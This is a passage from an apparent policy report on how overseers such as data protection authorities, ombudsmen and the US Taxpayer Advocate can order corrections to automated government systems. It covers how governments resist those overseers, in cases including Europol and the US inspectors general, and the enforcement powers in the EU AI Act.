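This most resembled a reconfiguration order, but it mainly concerned assessments and other obligations, and the ministry could keep the cameras on while it worked on them. A proper assessment can lead to real changes if it finds a risk nobody had considered. But officials who write one after buying and installing a system have an incentive to conclude that the system is acceptable. Under Green's proposal for approval before use, the ministry would have had to make its case while it could still choose something else.

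The software's mistakes may matter more to a camp resident than missing documents. If the software flags an argument in a food queue as a threat, guards may arrive expecting violence. The authority published findings on the ministry's cooperation, assessments and compliance with data protection law, but no measurements of such errors.

### What data protection law can reach

None of the five authorities measured how often the system it reviewed was wrong. Datatilsynet came closest, because it had to weigh Smittestopp's benefits against its intrusion on privacy. In Sweden, journalists had tested whether the model was fair, but IMY closed its case before deciding anything about the model. The Irish commission examined the legal basis, storage, information to the public and risk assessment, but not how often the software confused two faces.

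This is partly because data protection authorities have more experience with law than with testing software, and partly because legal grounds are easier to prove. An authority can read a statute and find that it doesn't mention facial templates. To show that a fraud model discriminates, the authority needs the model's results, reliable information about who committed fraud, and a defensible view of how much difference between groups is too much.

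*COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*, an article about Smittestopp, argues that Norway largely reduced the legal question to GDPR compliance and left out a meaningful discussion of tracing apps as a response to a pandemic. Something similar could happen with a benefits system. A parliament could give the agency a clear legal basis for its care-scoring tool without changing how the tool ranks people.

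If the agency records "no difficulty" for a question that nobody answered, a data protection authority might still be able to order it to correct the record, because the entry is arguably inaccurate personal data about the applicant. The authority would have a much weaker case for saying how heavily dementia should count, because that is a question of care policy.

The authority would find it harder to act against the chatbot, because a false appeal deadline is not personal data and the accuracy rule does not obviously apply to it. The authority could order the agency to stop storing claimants' conversations without good reason, but that would not correct the 60-day deadline the chatbot gives them. The EU's AI Act includes separate corrective powers and covers some risks that privacy law does not, but a data protection authority using only the GDPR would have to leave the wrong deadline to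 an ombudsman or a court.

Orders based on a missing legal foundation also tend to cover the whole system. If the agency has no lawful basis for using the data, fixing one default or adding a telephone call will not make the system lawful, and the authority can do little except stop it or give the government time to legislate. An authority that had tested the scoring tool could order a narrower change, and might leave the ranking in place for the great majority of applicants, whose forms were complete.

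### Threats, orders and cases nobody hears about

None of these five cases is a clear example of a final order changing a system that a public body was using every day. Smittestopp was switched off after a notice, and the Swedish model after a request for information. The Austrian system had not yet launched nationwide, the Irish department appealed, and the outcome of the Greek case is unclear.

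The power to give orders can still be useful. The Norwegian institute disagreed with Datatilsynet but obeyed within days, which it might not have done for an office that could only recommend. An agency that expects to lose has good reason to give in early and avoid a formal decision. Final orders therefore go mostly to agencies that think they can win or find compliance unacceptable, much as the European Ombudsman's formal recommendations go mostly to institutions that have already resisted. Comparing formal orders with ordinary recommendations would therefore make orders look less effective than they are.

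Much of the difference in speed also comes from the systems themselves. Norway could do without a tracing app more easily while infections were low, and the Swedish agency could still select claims for checking in other ways. Millions of people use Ireland's card daily, and it had cost €69 million by 2020, according to Farries. These cases suggest that a threatened ban gets quick results if the agency has a tolerable substitute and leads to a long dispute if it does not. But the substitute may matter more than the overseer's power, and five cases are too few to separate their effects.

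Even the successful threats had drawbacks. The Norwegian institute gave up its app before it could test the app's value, and the Swedish parents never got a ruling. Neither the agencies nor the authority had to prove anything in court, so an early withdrawal can hide a regulator's mistake as well as an agency's.

Orders that agencies obey without contest are under-reported. If an authority tells a town council to remove a field from its housing software and the council does so, there is no appeal for a newspaper to cover. The five cases here attracted attention because they involved a pandemic, a press investigation, a card that millions of people use, asylum seekers or a long lawsuit. Public bodies probably contest orders less often than these cases suggest.

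Orders that an authority never issues are even harder to find. An authority with a small legal budget may see a case like Austria's, which took five years and ended in defeat, and send a reprimand instead of an order. It may also challenge only a missing document, because it would need statistics to prove that a score is biased. In the published record, the decision to leave the score alone looks the same as finding nothing wrong with it.

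## Orders that override one person's decision

European data protection authorities can act against a whole system. The power to order an individual override, which corrects only one person's result, is much narrower. An Australian case shows what can happen when no overseer has that power.

### More than two months without an income

A foreign citizen, identified in the ombudsman's report as Mr D, was living in Australia with his wife and two children. The Department of Home Affairs refused him a protection visa, and he appealed to a tribunal. The tribunal sent his case to one division and his family's to another, and declined his request to hear them together. The first division set aside the refusal and told the department to reconsider. Three months later the second division said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D, because the first had already decided his case.

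The department recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction but left out the reason. Its software then treated Mr D as someone who had never made a valid appeal. In October 2023 it automatically cancelled his bridging visa, the temporary visa he held while he waited. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellation unlawful. The software, which was not AI, had applied a fixed rule to an incomplete record.

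Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which showed the mistake. The department told Mr D to apply for a new bridging visa and then rejected two applications. It rejected the first because it wrongly believed he had no visa application still under consideration. It rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, which was true only because the department had not checked information it already held. Meanwhile, his employer had suspended him. When he and his wife complained that they had no income, the department replied that it could not review a decision once made, and that he should stop sending new complaints. By the time it granted his third application, the family had been without its only income for more than two months.

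In September 2025, almost two years after the cancellation, the ombudsman published six recommendations, and the department agreed to all of them. It promised to apologise for the cancellation and the two rejections, tell Mr D how to claim compensation, and handle any claim quickly. It also promised to review how it records tribunal decisions and why the correction took so long. The acceptance rate was therefore 100%, but Mr D had already had a visa again for well over a year, so none of the recommendations could shorten his period without income. The department also did not promise to pay him compensation, only to consider a claim.

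An overseer with an override power could have read the tribunal's decision and ordered the department to restore the visa. This would have helped only if Mr D had reached the overseer early and the overseer had acted within days. A phone call from an investigator might have worked too, though the department had already ignored the tribunal's decision when his lawyer sent it.

### Orders inside the US tax agency

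In the United States, the National Taxpayer Advocate's office has a power of this kind for tax cases: it can issue a Taxpayer Assistance Order. The Advocate reports directly to Congress, but the office is inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, so it is less separate from the agency than an ombudsman is.

Section 7811 of the US tax code, *Taxpayer Assistance Orders* (2021), lets the Advocate issue an order if a taxpayer is suffering or about to suffer "significant hardship" because of how the IRS is administering the law. The IRS's *TAS Taxpayer Assistance Orders (TAOs)* (2025), a chapter of its staff manual, lists examples of such hardship, including a delay of more than 30 days, large professional fees, lasting harm, and a system that fails to work as intended. The hardship must exist when the Advocate's office issues the order, and the facts and the law must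 support relief. Mr D would easily have met a similar test.

The Advocate's office can order the IRS to release property it has seized, stop an action, refrain from one, or take any action the law permits. The office cannot decide how much tax someone owes, but it can order the IRS to reconsider the amount. If a taxpayer offers to settle a debt for less than the full amount, for example, the office can order the IRS to consider the offer faster but cannot order it to accept.

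The official who receives an order must obey it or appeal in writing. Only the Advocate, the Commissioner who heads the IRS, or the Deputy Commissioner may modify or rescind it, and whoever does so must give the Advocate a written explanation, according to the US Code (2016). The Advocate can delegate these powers within the office. If an official does not reply, the Advocate's staff can treat the silence as an appeal and take the matter to the official's manager. The Advocate must tell Congress about any order that the IRS failed to honour on time.

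Appeals can be slow. Once a dispute reaches the Advocate personally, the manual generally allows 30 days for the head of the IRS division to reply, 30 for the Advocate to decide, and 30 for the Deputy Commissioner. A fully contested order might therefore have taken Mr D at least as long as his three applications did. During an appeal, the IRS may not do anything that would harm the taxpayer's position on the matter in dispute. This protects a taxpayer whose property the IRS is about to sell, but it doesn't get a refund to someone who is waiting for one.

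The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *TAS Advocacy* (2024) and the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) give the outcomes for the two most recent fiscal years, which run from October to September:

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IRS complied | 718 | 73 |
| IRS complied after the Advocate's office modified the order | 3 | 2 |
| Advocate's office rescinded the order | 33 | 9 |
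| Still pending | 297 | 11 |
| Total issued | 1,051 | 95 |

The IRS complied with 96% of completed orders in 2024 and 89% in 2025. Neither the Commissioner nor the Deputy Commissioner rescinded any of them. But the office does not publish a count of appeals. Some pending orders may have been under appeal, and the office may have rescinded other orders because the IRS raised a good objection.

The orders mostly concerned overdue work. In 2025, 72% went to a single division that had failed to act on earlier requests, and the most common subject was an unprocessed amended tax return. As with the Canadian information commissioner's orders about late replies, a high compliance rate for such orders is weak evidence of how an agency would respond if told its answer was wrong.

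The Advocate's office also settles far more cases by request than by order. It sent the IRS more than 223,800 individual requests in 2025, or about 2,350 for every order. As in Canada, the possibility of an order may explain part of the requests' success. Orders also cannot supply missing staff. The office issued few orders in one pandemic year because the IRS was unable to comply with most of them.

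A large group order had limited success for a similar reason. In September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new claims for a pandemic tax credit because it feared that many were improper. The next month the Advocate's office issued a single order covering more than 900 businesses and over 2,000 delayed claims. The order required the IRS only to decide each claim or take the next formal step on it, not to pay. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that the IRS took no action for many months. The two sides eventually agreed on a process for submitting requests in batches. By November 2024 the IRS had processed about 10,500 of the 26,000 credit claims from taxpayers the office was helping, though many of the rest had arrived later.

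The Advocate also depends on the agency for some legal advice. Staff can ask the IRS's own lawyers whether the law supports an order. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) proposes legislation to clarify that the Advocate may hire legal counsel. An overseer of AI systems would have a similar problem if only the agency's engineers could tell it whether a result was wrong.

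### Directives for a whole group of taxpayers

When a problem affects many people, the Advocate can issue a Taxpayer Advocate Directive to direct the IRS to change a procedure or give relief to a group. The Commissioner delegated this power in 1998, whereas Congress created the power to issue individual orders. In 2019 Congress wrote into law the process for replying to directives and appealing refusals (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2021).

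The Advocate usually sends a proposed directive before a formal one. Under the IRS's *Procedures for Taxpayer Advocate Directives* (2025), the Deputy Commissioner has between 45 and 90 days to comply with a formal directive, modify it or rescind it, and must explain any change in writing. The Advocate then has up to 90 days to appeal to the Commissioner, who has another 90 to decide. Meanwhile, the IRS can carry on as before, provided it does nothing that would make later compliance impossible. If everyone used the full time, the process would last 270 days, during which the hypothetical care-scoring tool would misrank about 770 more people.

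An IRS web page lists seven directives issued between 2010 and 2022, and the agency contested at least five. Its division heads appealed all three from 2010 and one from 2011, but the Advocate upheld one of the 2010 directives after the divisions objected. In 2022 senior officials partly modified and partly rescinded a directive about using scanners to read paper tax returns. The list may be incomplete, because it includes a directive numbered 2012-3 but not 2012-1 or 2012-2. The Advocate issued no directives in fiscal 2025.

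Another directive ordered the IRS to clear its backlog of amended returns by 29 December 2021, or to produce a detailed plan by 8 December. O'Donnell (2021) replied for the agency on 8 December in *Taxpayer Advocate Directive (TAD) 2021-2*. Four years later, amended returns were still the most common reason people went to the Advocate for help. This does not show that the IRS disobeyed, since new returns had arrived since then.

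The contrast between orders and directives is useful because both involve the same office and the same agency. The IRS obeyed about nine in ten of the individual orders that reached an outcome, but formally resisted most of the known directives. Critics of persuasion would expect this pattern if agencies accept corrections to one file more readily than expensive changes to a procedure. But the difference could also arise because directives have a weaker legal basis, or because the Advocate probably saves them for the hardest disputes. Seven directives is also a small sample.

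### What an override can do about an AI system

An individual override does not change the agency's policy, including the weight the care-scoring tool gives to each answer. To help the mother with dementia, the overseer only has to show that her record is wrong, which takes far less evidence than measuring how often the tool makes mistakes.

This is especially helpful with a trained model, whose results even the agency may be unable to explain. Suppose a fraud model stops a nurse's benefit after flagging her as likely to have been at work on the days she claimed to be looking after a sick child. Her employer's attendance records can settle whether she was at work, even if nobody can explain why the model flagged her.

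A mistaken override is also fairly easy to undo, because the agency can stop the nurse's payments again and nobody else is affected. It is harder to undo when the service is scarce. Once the mother has a home-care place, taking it away would be cruel, and the person who would otherwise have had it is still waiting.

The software might undo a correct override too. If the tool recalculates its ranking every night from the same incomplete form, the mother could be back in 300th place by morning. The order should require the agency to correct the underlying record or protect the new result from recalculation. If the law prescribes the automated result, as it does for the Australian aged-care tool that assessors cannot override, an overseer limited to lawful remedies could not order a different one.

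Overrides help only people who complain, which is their greatest weakness. Mr D had a lawyer, knew he had won at the tribunal, and kept applying. Many people would have given up or not known that anything was wrong. In the United States, about 3.6 million taxpayers received late refunds in fiscal 2025, while the Advocate's office took on 229,760 cases of all kinds. Even if all of those cases had concerned late refunds, the office would have heard from only about 6% of the people affected.

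Helping those people does not remove the cause of the delay. The IRS holds some refunds when the income or tax withheld on a return does not match its own records. Nearly 98,000 people went to the Advocate about these holds in three years. Many holds are probably justified, since the check is meant to catch fraud, but releasing one person's refund does not make the check more accurate.

Overrides can even prolong a fault. The people who complain most persistently are the most likely to sue or go to a newspaper, and an agency that quietly corrects their cases loses its best-informed critics. When Home Affairs restored Mr D's visa, it wrote that it trusted this "resolves the matter", but another applicant whose case the tribunal had split might have had the same problem the following week.

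### When similar overrides should prompt a review

Counting cases can reveal such a pattern. The Advocate's staff noticed a rise in complaints about refunds owed to people who had died. They told the IRS, which found and fixed an error in how it processed the form that relatives use to claim the money. These cases then fell by 30%, from 12,230 in fiscal 2024 to 8,539 in 2025. The office credits the fix, although its total caseload also fell by about 10%. These refunds were still among the three most common subjects of its orders.

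If the cause of an override is a fixed rule or a recording practice that could affect other people, one case should be enough to make the agency search for them. After Mr D complained, for example, Home Affairs could have looked for every bridging visa its software had cancelled because of a "no jurisdiction" entry. If the cause is unclear, as it often will be with a trained model, five similar overrides within 12 months should lead the overseer to test a sample of the system's other results. These thresholds are suggestions inferred from the American and Australian cases. Neither office has proposed them, and the National Taxpayer Advocate does not describe a fixed number of cases that triggers a review.

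The right threshold depends on how many affected people complain. If a share *c* of them obtain an override, *k* overrides imply that the fault has affected about *k*/*c* people. If one in 20 obtains an override, five overrides imply about 100 affected people, the number the scoring tool would misrank in five weeks. If one in 100 does, five overrides imply about 500 people, or 25 weeks of misranking. The threshold should therefore be lower for a system that mostly handles people who are too ill or isolated to complain.

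A very large system could reach five cases through ordinary typing errors, so the first review should take little work and should not automatically suspend anything. Testing 100 results might be enough to start with, but the overseer should choose ones that resemble the five, because a purely random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of missing a fault that affects 2% of results.

An agency could try to stay below the threshold by correcting the fifth case before the overseer issues an order. The count should therefore include every correction that follows a complaint, even without an order. Counting only orders would miss nearly everything, since in fiscal 2025 the Advocate's office received 38,381 cases about amended returns but issued 28 orders about them. The overseer should also decide which cases are similar, because an agency could record one half-empty form as a typing error and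 the next as an assessor's mistake.

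## How governments push back against overseers

An agency that dislikes a recommendation can usually get its way by doing very little. Ignoring a binding order is unlawful, so a government that objects to one has to appeal it, defy it, change the law, or replace the people who issued it. The table gives one case of each method.

| Method | Used against | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing without following through | Recommendation | Canada's federal police agreed in 2021 to assess new technology properly, and in 2024 were still failing to check some suppliers |
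| Accepting only in principle | Recommendation | Australia accepted all the Robodebt recommendations at least in principle in 2023, but its health department had not complied with two of them by 2026 |
| Missing deadlines | Recommendation | Canada's government announced a review of its access law in June 2025 and had no visible progress by February 2026 |
| Disputing the finding | Recommendation | Britain's pensions department rejected a finding that official leaflets could mislead people |
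| Appeal | Order | Ireland's welfare department went to court over its facial templates |
| Disobedience | Order | Canada's defence minister let a deadline pass without replying or appealing |
| Changing the law | Order | EU legislators let Europol keep data that a regulator had told it to delete |
| Removing the power | Order | Canadian officials reportedly suggested revisiting their commissioner's power to issue orders |
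| Removing the people | Either | The US president dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night |

An agency that disputes a finding has to give reasons, which a court can examine, as English judges did in the pensions case. If it instead accepts a recommendation "in principle", it agrees with the aim but not necessarily with the proposed method, so it is hard to say later whether it did what it agreed to.

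A government can delay acting on recommendations without giving reasons. Caroline Maynard, Canada's Information Commissioner, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates in February 2026 that, as far as she knew, the government had implemented none of the 38 recommendations another committee had made about the access law. The Treasury Board, which is responsible for that law, had announced a review the previous June. Maynard wrote to its president in July and again in December to say that the review needed to start, and received no answer. A government MP suggested that officials might be working on it in the background, and Maynard agreed that she could not know. Because the government had not refused anything, she had no decision to challenge.

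### Europol's order to delete

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses data that national police forces send it. Under its 2016 regulation, it could process data only about people with an established link to crime, such as suspects and witnesses. But some datasets were so large that Europol could not tell straight away whom they concerned, and it sometimes kept them for years.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces privacy law against EU bodies. It opened an inquiry into Europol in April 2019 and admonished the agency in September 2020. Europol responded by moving the unchecked datasets into a separate, secure environment, which made people less likely to use or share them, but it continued to store them.

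On 3 January 2022 the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, moved from criticising Europol to giving it an order. Europol had to sort each new dataset within six months of receiving it, by working out which people fell into the permitted categories, and erase whatever it had not sorted. It had 12 months to do the same for the datasets it already held, and had to report its progress every three months. The supervisor could not fine Europol if it disobeyed, according to a question-and-answer document from the EDPS (2022).

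Europol objected that the order would damage its ability to analyse large datasets for national police forces. The EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, called the risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022).

The EU was already negotiating changes to Europol's regulation. On 19 January, 16 days after the order, national delegations discussed adding an article about the data Europol held. A Council document from the following week says the article would clarify the position of the data "in particular in the context of" the supervisor's decision. That passage, reproduced in *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 8 May 2025*, leaves little doubt that the order prompted the article.

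The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the amended regulation on 8 June 2022. One new article gave Europol a new period to sort the data it already had. Another allowed it, on certain conditions, to keep processing unsorted data from before 28 June if the data supported an open criminal investigation. The regulation took effect on 28 June, six days before the order's first six-month deadline could have expired.

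The order still had some effect. In August 2022 Europol told the supervisor that it was carrying out certain points of the decision and had deleted some of the data. It would not say what its position would be when the 12 months ran out.

Wiewiórowski asked the EU's General Court in September 2022 to annul the two articles. The EDPS (2022) argued that legislators had retroactively legalised unlawful processing and "moved the goalposts" for an independent authority. If legislators could do this whenever they disliked a decision, supervisors might start to consider political preferences before making one.

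The General Court dismissed the case in September 2023 without ruling on that argument. It held that the supervisor, like an ordinary person or company, had to show that the articles directly concerned him. The articles changed the rules he enforced but not his powers to enforce them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023). The court added that an administrative decision cannot limit what legislators may enact.

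He appealed, and in May 2025 the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended sending the case back for a full hearing. According to Riehle (2025), in *AG*, the Advocate General thought the supervisor had convincingly shown how the articles could affect his own legal position. The judges disagreed and dismissed the appeal on 17 November 2026, a date confirmed by CDE Universitat de València (2026). As Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, the ruling does not establish that the amendment was lawful or that Europol's continued use of the data respected people's rights. Almost five years after the order, the supervisor still had no answer to either question.

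### Evasion or democratic correction

The main reason to call this evasion is the treatment of old data. Legislators may widen a police agency's powers, but here they also excused past conduct that a regulator had found unlawful, and did so before the deadline for correcting it. People with no link to a crime whose data the police had passed on lost a protection they had just gained, and few of them can have known they were in the files. The governments in the Council also had a stake in the outcome, because their own police forces had supplied the datasets and wanted Europol to keep analysing them. Agence Europe reports that member states considered the data crucial for investigations.

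The other reading starts from a gap in the 2016 regulation, which set no explicit time limit for sorting this kind of data. The supervisor took his six-month limit from a neighbouring rule by analogy. That was reasonable, but it was still a choice about how long police may hold information, and elected legislators can make a different one. The Parliament told the court that it had legitimately used its power to amend the law. The Council warned that if the supervisor could sue over this amendment, he might be able to challenge any data protection law, which would make such laws difficult to change.

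There was also a practical argument for including the old data. If legislators had decided that Europol could hold large datasets in future, making it delete similar ones from open investigations might have destroyed evidence to enforce a rule they had just replaced.

Both readings seem partly right. Widening Europol's powers for the future was an ordinary democratic correction, whatever one thinks of the policy. The exemption for past data is harder to defend, because it covered a breach that one agency had already committed and was drafted with the supervisor's decision in mind. But legislators did vote on the exemption, whereas Europol had kept the data for years before the order without any vote. The Greens, who had voted against the reform, called for an urgent debate when the supervisor sued, so the politicians responsible at least had to defend their decision in public.

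Legislators could have been more open about it. In June 2022, the supervisor had to write to the Parliament and the Council for documents about the connection between his order and the new articles. New Zealand's Cabinet, by contrast, has to publish its reasons if it vetoes an ombudsman's decision on official information. A similar rule for legislation would make ministers name the order they wanted to reverse and explain what would happen to the people it protected.

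Suppose an overseer orders a benefits agency to stop its home-care tool from scoring unanswered questions as "no difficulty", and parliament then passes a law that allows the practice. If the law applies only to future forms, voters know that parliament is responsible. If it also covers old forms, families who were about to get a new assessment lose it, and parliament should have to say that the law takes those assessments away.

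The regulation, as amended in 2022, also expanded Europol's role in using AI. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) reports that a further proposal would give the agency "unprecedented access" to personal data. If legislators adopt it, the supervisor's next order could face the same response.

### Canada's order power under review

In Canada, the threat is to the order-making power itself, which Maynard has held since 2019. According to John Brassard, an opposition MP, a memo to the Prime Minister dated 11 June 2025 said that her growing number of orders was creating a significant administrative burden. Brassard said he had obtained the memo through the access law. He also said that in September, Treasury Board officials suggested the government might need to revisit the power.

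Luc Thériault, an MP from another party, described the same suggestion when Maynard appeared before the ethics committee. She replied that she knew of "rumours" or "discussions" and was adamantly opposed to any change, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. She said that before 2019, institutions had often ignored her office's recommendations.

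She had been equally firm with the government operations committee, telling it that revisiting the power would be a step backward and that only 3% of her orders reached court. In her own annual figures, the share for 2025–26 was closer to 6%, which is still low.

When she testified in February 2026, the government had not published its policy paper, so there was no formal proposal to end the power. Parliament created the power by statute, and officials cannot remove it without going back to Parliament.

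The memo's complaint deserves some sympathy, because a department that must answer an old request by a fixed date may have to take staff away from newer requests. Maynard suggested sending the Privy Council Office's historical records to Library and Archives Canada. That would address the burden without reducing her power, though archives staff would then have to review the records.

### The American removals of 2025

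US inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse in federal departments. They can demand documents but have no general power to stop a department's programmes or reverse its decisions.

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general, and he had done neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general. She reasoned that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later, so reinstatement would achieve too little to justify it.

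The dismissals are hard to call retaliation for particular findings, because Trump removed so many overseers at once and had appointed some of them himself in his first term. They were more a general refusal to work with overseers he had not chosen. Congress had protected the overseers by requiring a procedure for removal, but the president could violate it without having to reinstate them.

Two months later the Department of Homeland Security moved to eliminate nearly all the jobs in three of its oversight offices. One investigated civil rights complaints, one inspected immigration detention, and one helped people who had problems with immigration applications. Together they had about 300 staff. A department spokeswoman said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement and often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations".

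These offices could investigate, advise and report, but they could not order the department to release a detainee or change a policy. The spokeswoman complained about delay, which an investigation can cause even if it doesn't lead to an order. Advocacy groups sued in April 2025, arguing that the department could not close offices that Congress had required by law. The department told the court that the offices still existed and would carry out their statutory duties. Even if that was literally true, a complaints office that has lost nearly all its experienced staff cannot investigate much, and a judge would find it hard to say how many people it needs.

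### Does binding power provoke more retaliation?

Limited powers did not protect the American inspectors general or the Homeland Security offices from attack. Their cases contradict the common argument that overseers who can only recommend are left in peace, though not the related argument that binding power invites attack. Both suffered more than the EU's supervisor or Canada's commissioner has so far. Wiewiórowski, the EU supervisor, lost a dispute but kept his office and his powers. Maynard, the Canadian commissioner, has faced discussions about losing one power.

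Orders probably provoke more determined resistance than recommendations when they threaten something a government values, since an agency has less reason to fight a recommendation it can ignore. The memo Brassard described complained specifically about Maynard's orders, and the talk of revisiting her power followed a steep rise in their number. In the Europol case, the 2020 admonishment brought technical changes inside the agency, while the 2022 order brought a change in the law.

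Comparing the countries directly would be misleading. A US president has unusually direct control over federal officials, and the EU guarantees the independence of data protection authorities in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Legislators who grant an office binding power may also take more care to protect it. A fair test would list every overseer in a group of countries over perhaps 20 years, including those that were never attacked, and count attempts to cut their budgets, shorten their terms or dismiss them. It would have to exclude attempts to remove binding power, since only some of the offices have it.

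Even if the claim is true, it is a weak argument against granting the power to issue binding orders. If Canada's parliament took that power away from Maynard, she could still make recommendations, as she did before 2019. The argument is stronger if a government also punishes an office for its orders by cutting its investigators, because complainants would then be worse off than if the office had never issued any orders.

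South Africa shows how difficult it can be to recognise retaliation. President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended the Public Protector, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, in June 2022, days after she began investigating a theft of foreign currency from his farm. The timing suggested retaliation, but parliament had been considering her removal since well before then, the courts had severely criticised her work, and the Constitutional Court later upheld the suspension. In September 2023, after an inquiry had found misconduct and incompetence, the National Assembly removed her by 318 votes to 34. If the law had made it impossible to dismiss an overseer, she would have stayed in office despite those findings.

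### Protection for the office, whatever its powers

The South African rules required both specific grounds and a two-thirds vote, so the government had to make a case against Mkhwebane and then win opposition votes to remove her. That is considerably stronger protection than the American duty to give notice. A removal rule also needs a remedy, because otherwise the government can break the rule and still get the vacancy it wanted. If a court finds a dismissal unlawful, the overseer should normally return to work, or at least an independent deputy should take over until the legislature has chosen a successor.

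A fixed term gives an overseer little protection if the government can abolish the office through a reorganisation. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, more than two years before the commissioner's six-year term was due to end. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this had violated the office's independence, but only in April 2014, over two years after the commissioner had left. A reorganisation should let the current head finish the term in the new office, unless there are grounds for removal. It should also transfer open investigations, so that a family waiting for an answer about a faulty care score does not have to start again.

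Cutting an overseer's funding can be as effective as dismissing them. In 2014 the Australian government proposed abolishing the office of its information commissioner, who could make binding decisions about access to documents. The Senate never passed the bill, but the government had already withdrawn much of the office's funding. The office closed its Canberra premises, and the commissioner, John McMillan, worked from home. He kept his legal powers but had far fewer staff to help him use them. A legislature can reduce this danger by setting the overseer's budget itself for several years at a time, instead of letting the government or the agency under investigation set it each year.

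An overseer's place in government also affects how easily it can be dismantled. The Homeland Security offices were part of the department they examined, so its leaders could call the offices' investigators an operational obstacle and then eliminate their jobs. An ombudsman's office that reports to parliament and hires its own staff is harder to dismantle quietly, whether or not it can give orders.

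The Europol case suggests that overseers also need the right to go to court. The supervisor could issue an order, but when legislators overrode it, he could not get judges to consider whether they had undermined his independence. A statute or treaty can give an overseer the right to bring such a case, known as standing, and limit it to attacks on the office itself. An ombudsman whose budget is eliminated needs that right as much as a regulator whose order is overridden. Neither could use it to block a new policy merely because they disagreed with it.

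## Laws and proposals for power over deployed AI

Few laws give an outside office power specifically over AI systems. The broadest is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Mir (2024) explains in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* that the Act treats AI systems as potentially dangerous products, whether a company or a government uses them. Its enforcers are therefore market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulator that takes unsafe toys and machines off the market.

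### Fifteen working days under the AI Act

If an authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 of the Act requires the authority to check whether the system complies, with particular attention to risks for vulnerable groups. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can include disabling a system already in use. An "operator" can be the body that uses a system as well as the company that built it, so an authority can send the order directly to a benefits agency.

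If the operator misses the deadline, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system and notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months. This check suits a product sold across Europe better than a benefits tool used in only one country, which foreign regulators have little reason to examine. The agency can also go to its national courts.

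Fifteen working days is much shorter than the nine months that Ireland's Data Protection Commission gave the welfare department over its facial templates. But the Act sets no time limit for the evaluation that comes first, and the Irish inquiry took 47 months. Staffing may matter more than the deadline. When the Act was still a draft, the European Commission estimated that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to enforce it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties called this far too few in *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022).

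An authority can also act against high-risk systems that comply with the Act. If such a system still endangers people's health, safety or rights, or another public interest, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 82*. The legal category "high-risk" includes AI used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. An authority could therefore make a ministry change a lawful tool that ministers had approved, and the democratic objection to binding orders is strongest in such cases.

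Penalties are less certain, because each member state decides how far the Act's fines apply to its own public bodies. The fines, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, run up to €15 million for breaching most duties and up to €35 million for using a banned type of AI. A government can therefore exempt its agencies from fines, though they would still have to obey an order. The EU's own institutions have less protection. The European Data Protection Supervisor could not fine Europol in 2022, but under the AI Act it can fine EU bodies up to €1.5 million, as Mir notes.

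### Systems the Act does not reach, or not yet

The duties that matter most for a benefits agency do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems that governments use, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators said the main reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

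The Omnibus did not postpone Article 79, under which an authority checks whether a system complies with the rest of the Act. But few of the Act's rules will apply to a benefits tool until December 2027. The ban on certain practices and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot already apply. It is doubtful that an authority could use Article 82 in the meantime, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

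A high-risk system in use before the new date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must all comply by 2 August 2030. The original Act already set the 2030 deadline, but the Omnibus lets more systems wait until then by adding those launched in the 16 months after August 2026. Tying compliance to design changes also gives an agency a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would fix a fault.

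The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Mir expects it to cover a small part of government automation. Australia's job-seeker system and the software that cancelled Mr D's visa applied fixed rules, and similar European systems would probably fall outside the Act. The hypothetical care-scoring tool might too, unless its designers had trained it on data. The benefits chatbot is certainly AI, but it is probably not high-risk because it doesn't decide anyone's eligibility. An authority could make the agency tell claimants that they are talking to a machine, but would struggle to find a rule in the Act against the chatbot giving them the wrong deadline.

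Mir still considers the Act a remarkable step forward because it addresses many of the problems scholars had identified in automated government decisions. For example, it gives people a right to complain and, in some cases, a right to an explanation. But it does not let a market surveillance authority replace the result in an individual case.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sole charge of most systems built by the company that developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the benefits agency bought a finished chatbot from such a company, the AI Office would supervise the company and a national authority would supervise the agency. The AI Office can order changes by a set date and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. This puts pressure on the party that can alter the model, but only if the company has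 broken the Act.

### Ontario's privacy commissioner

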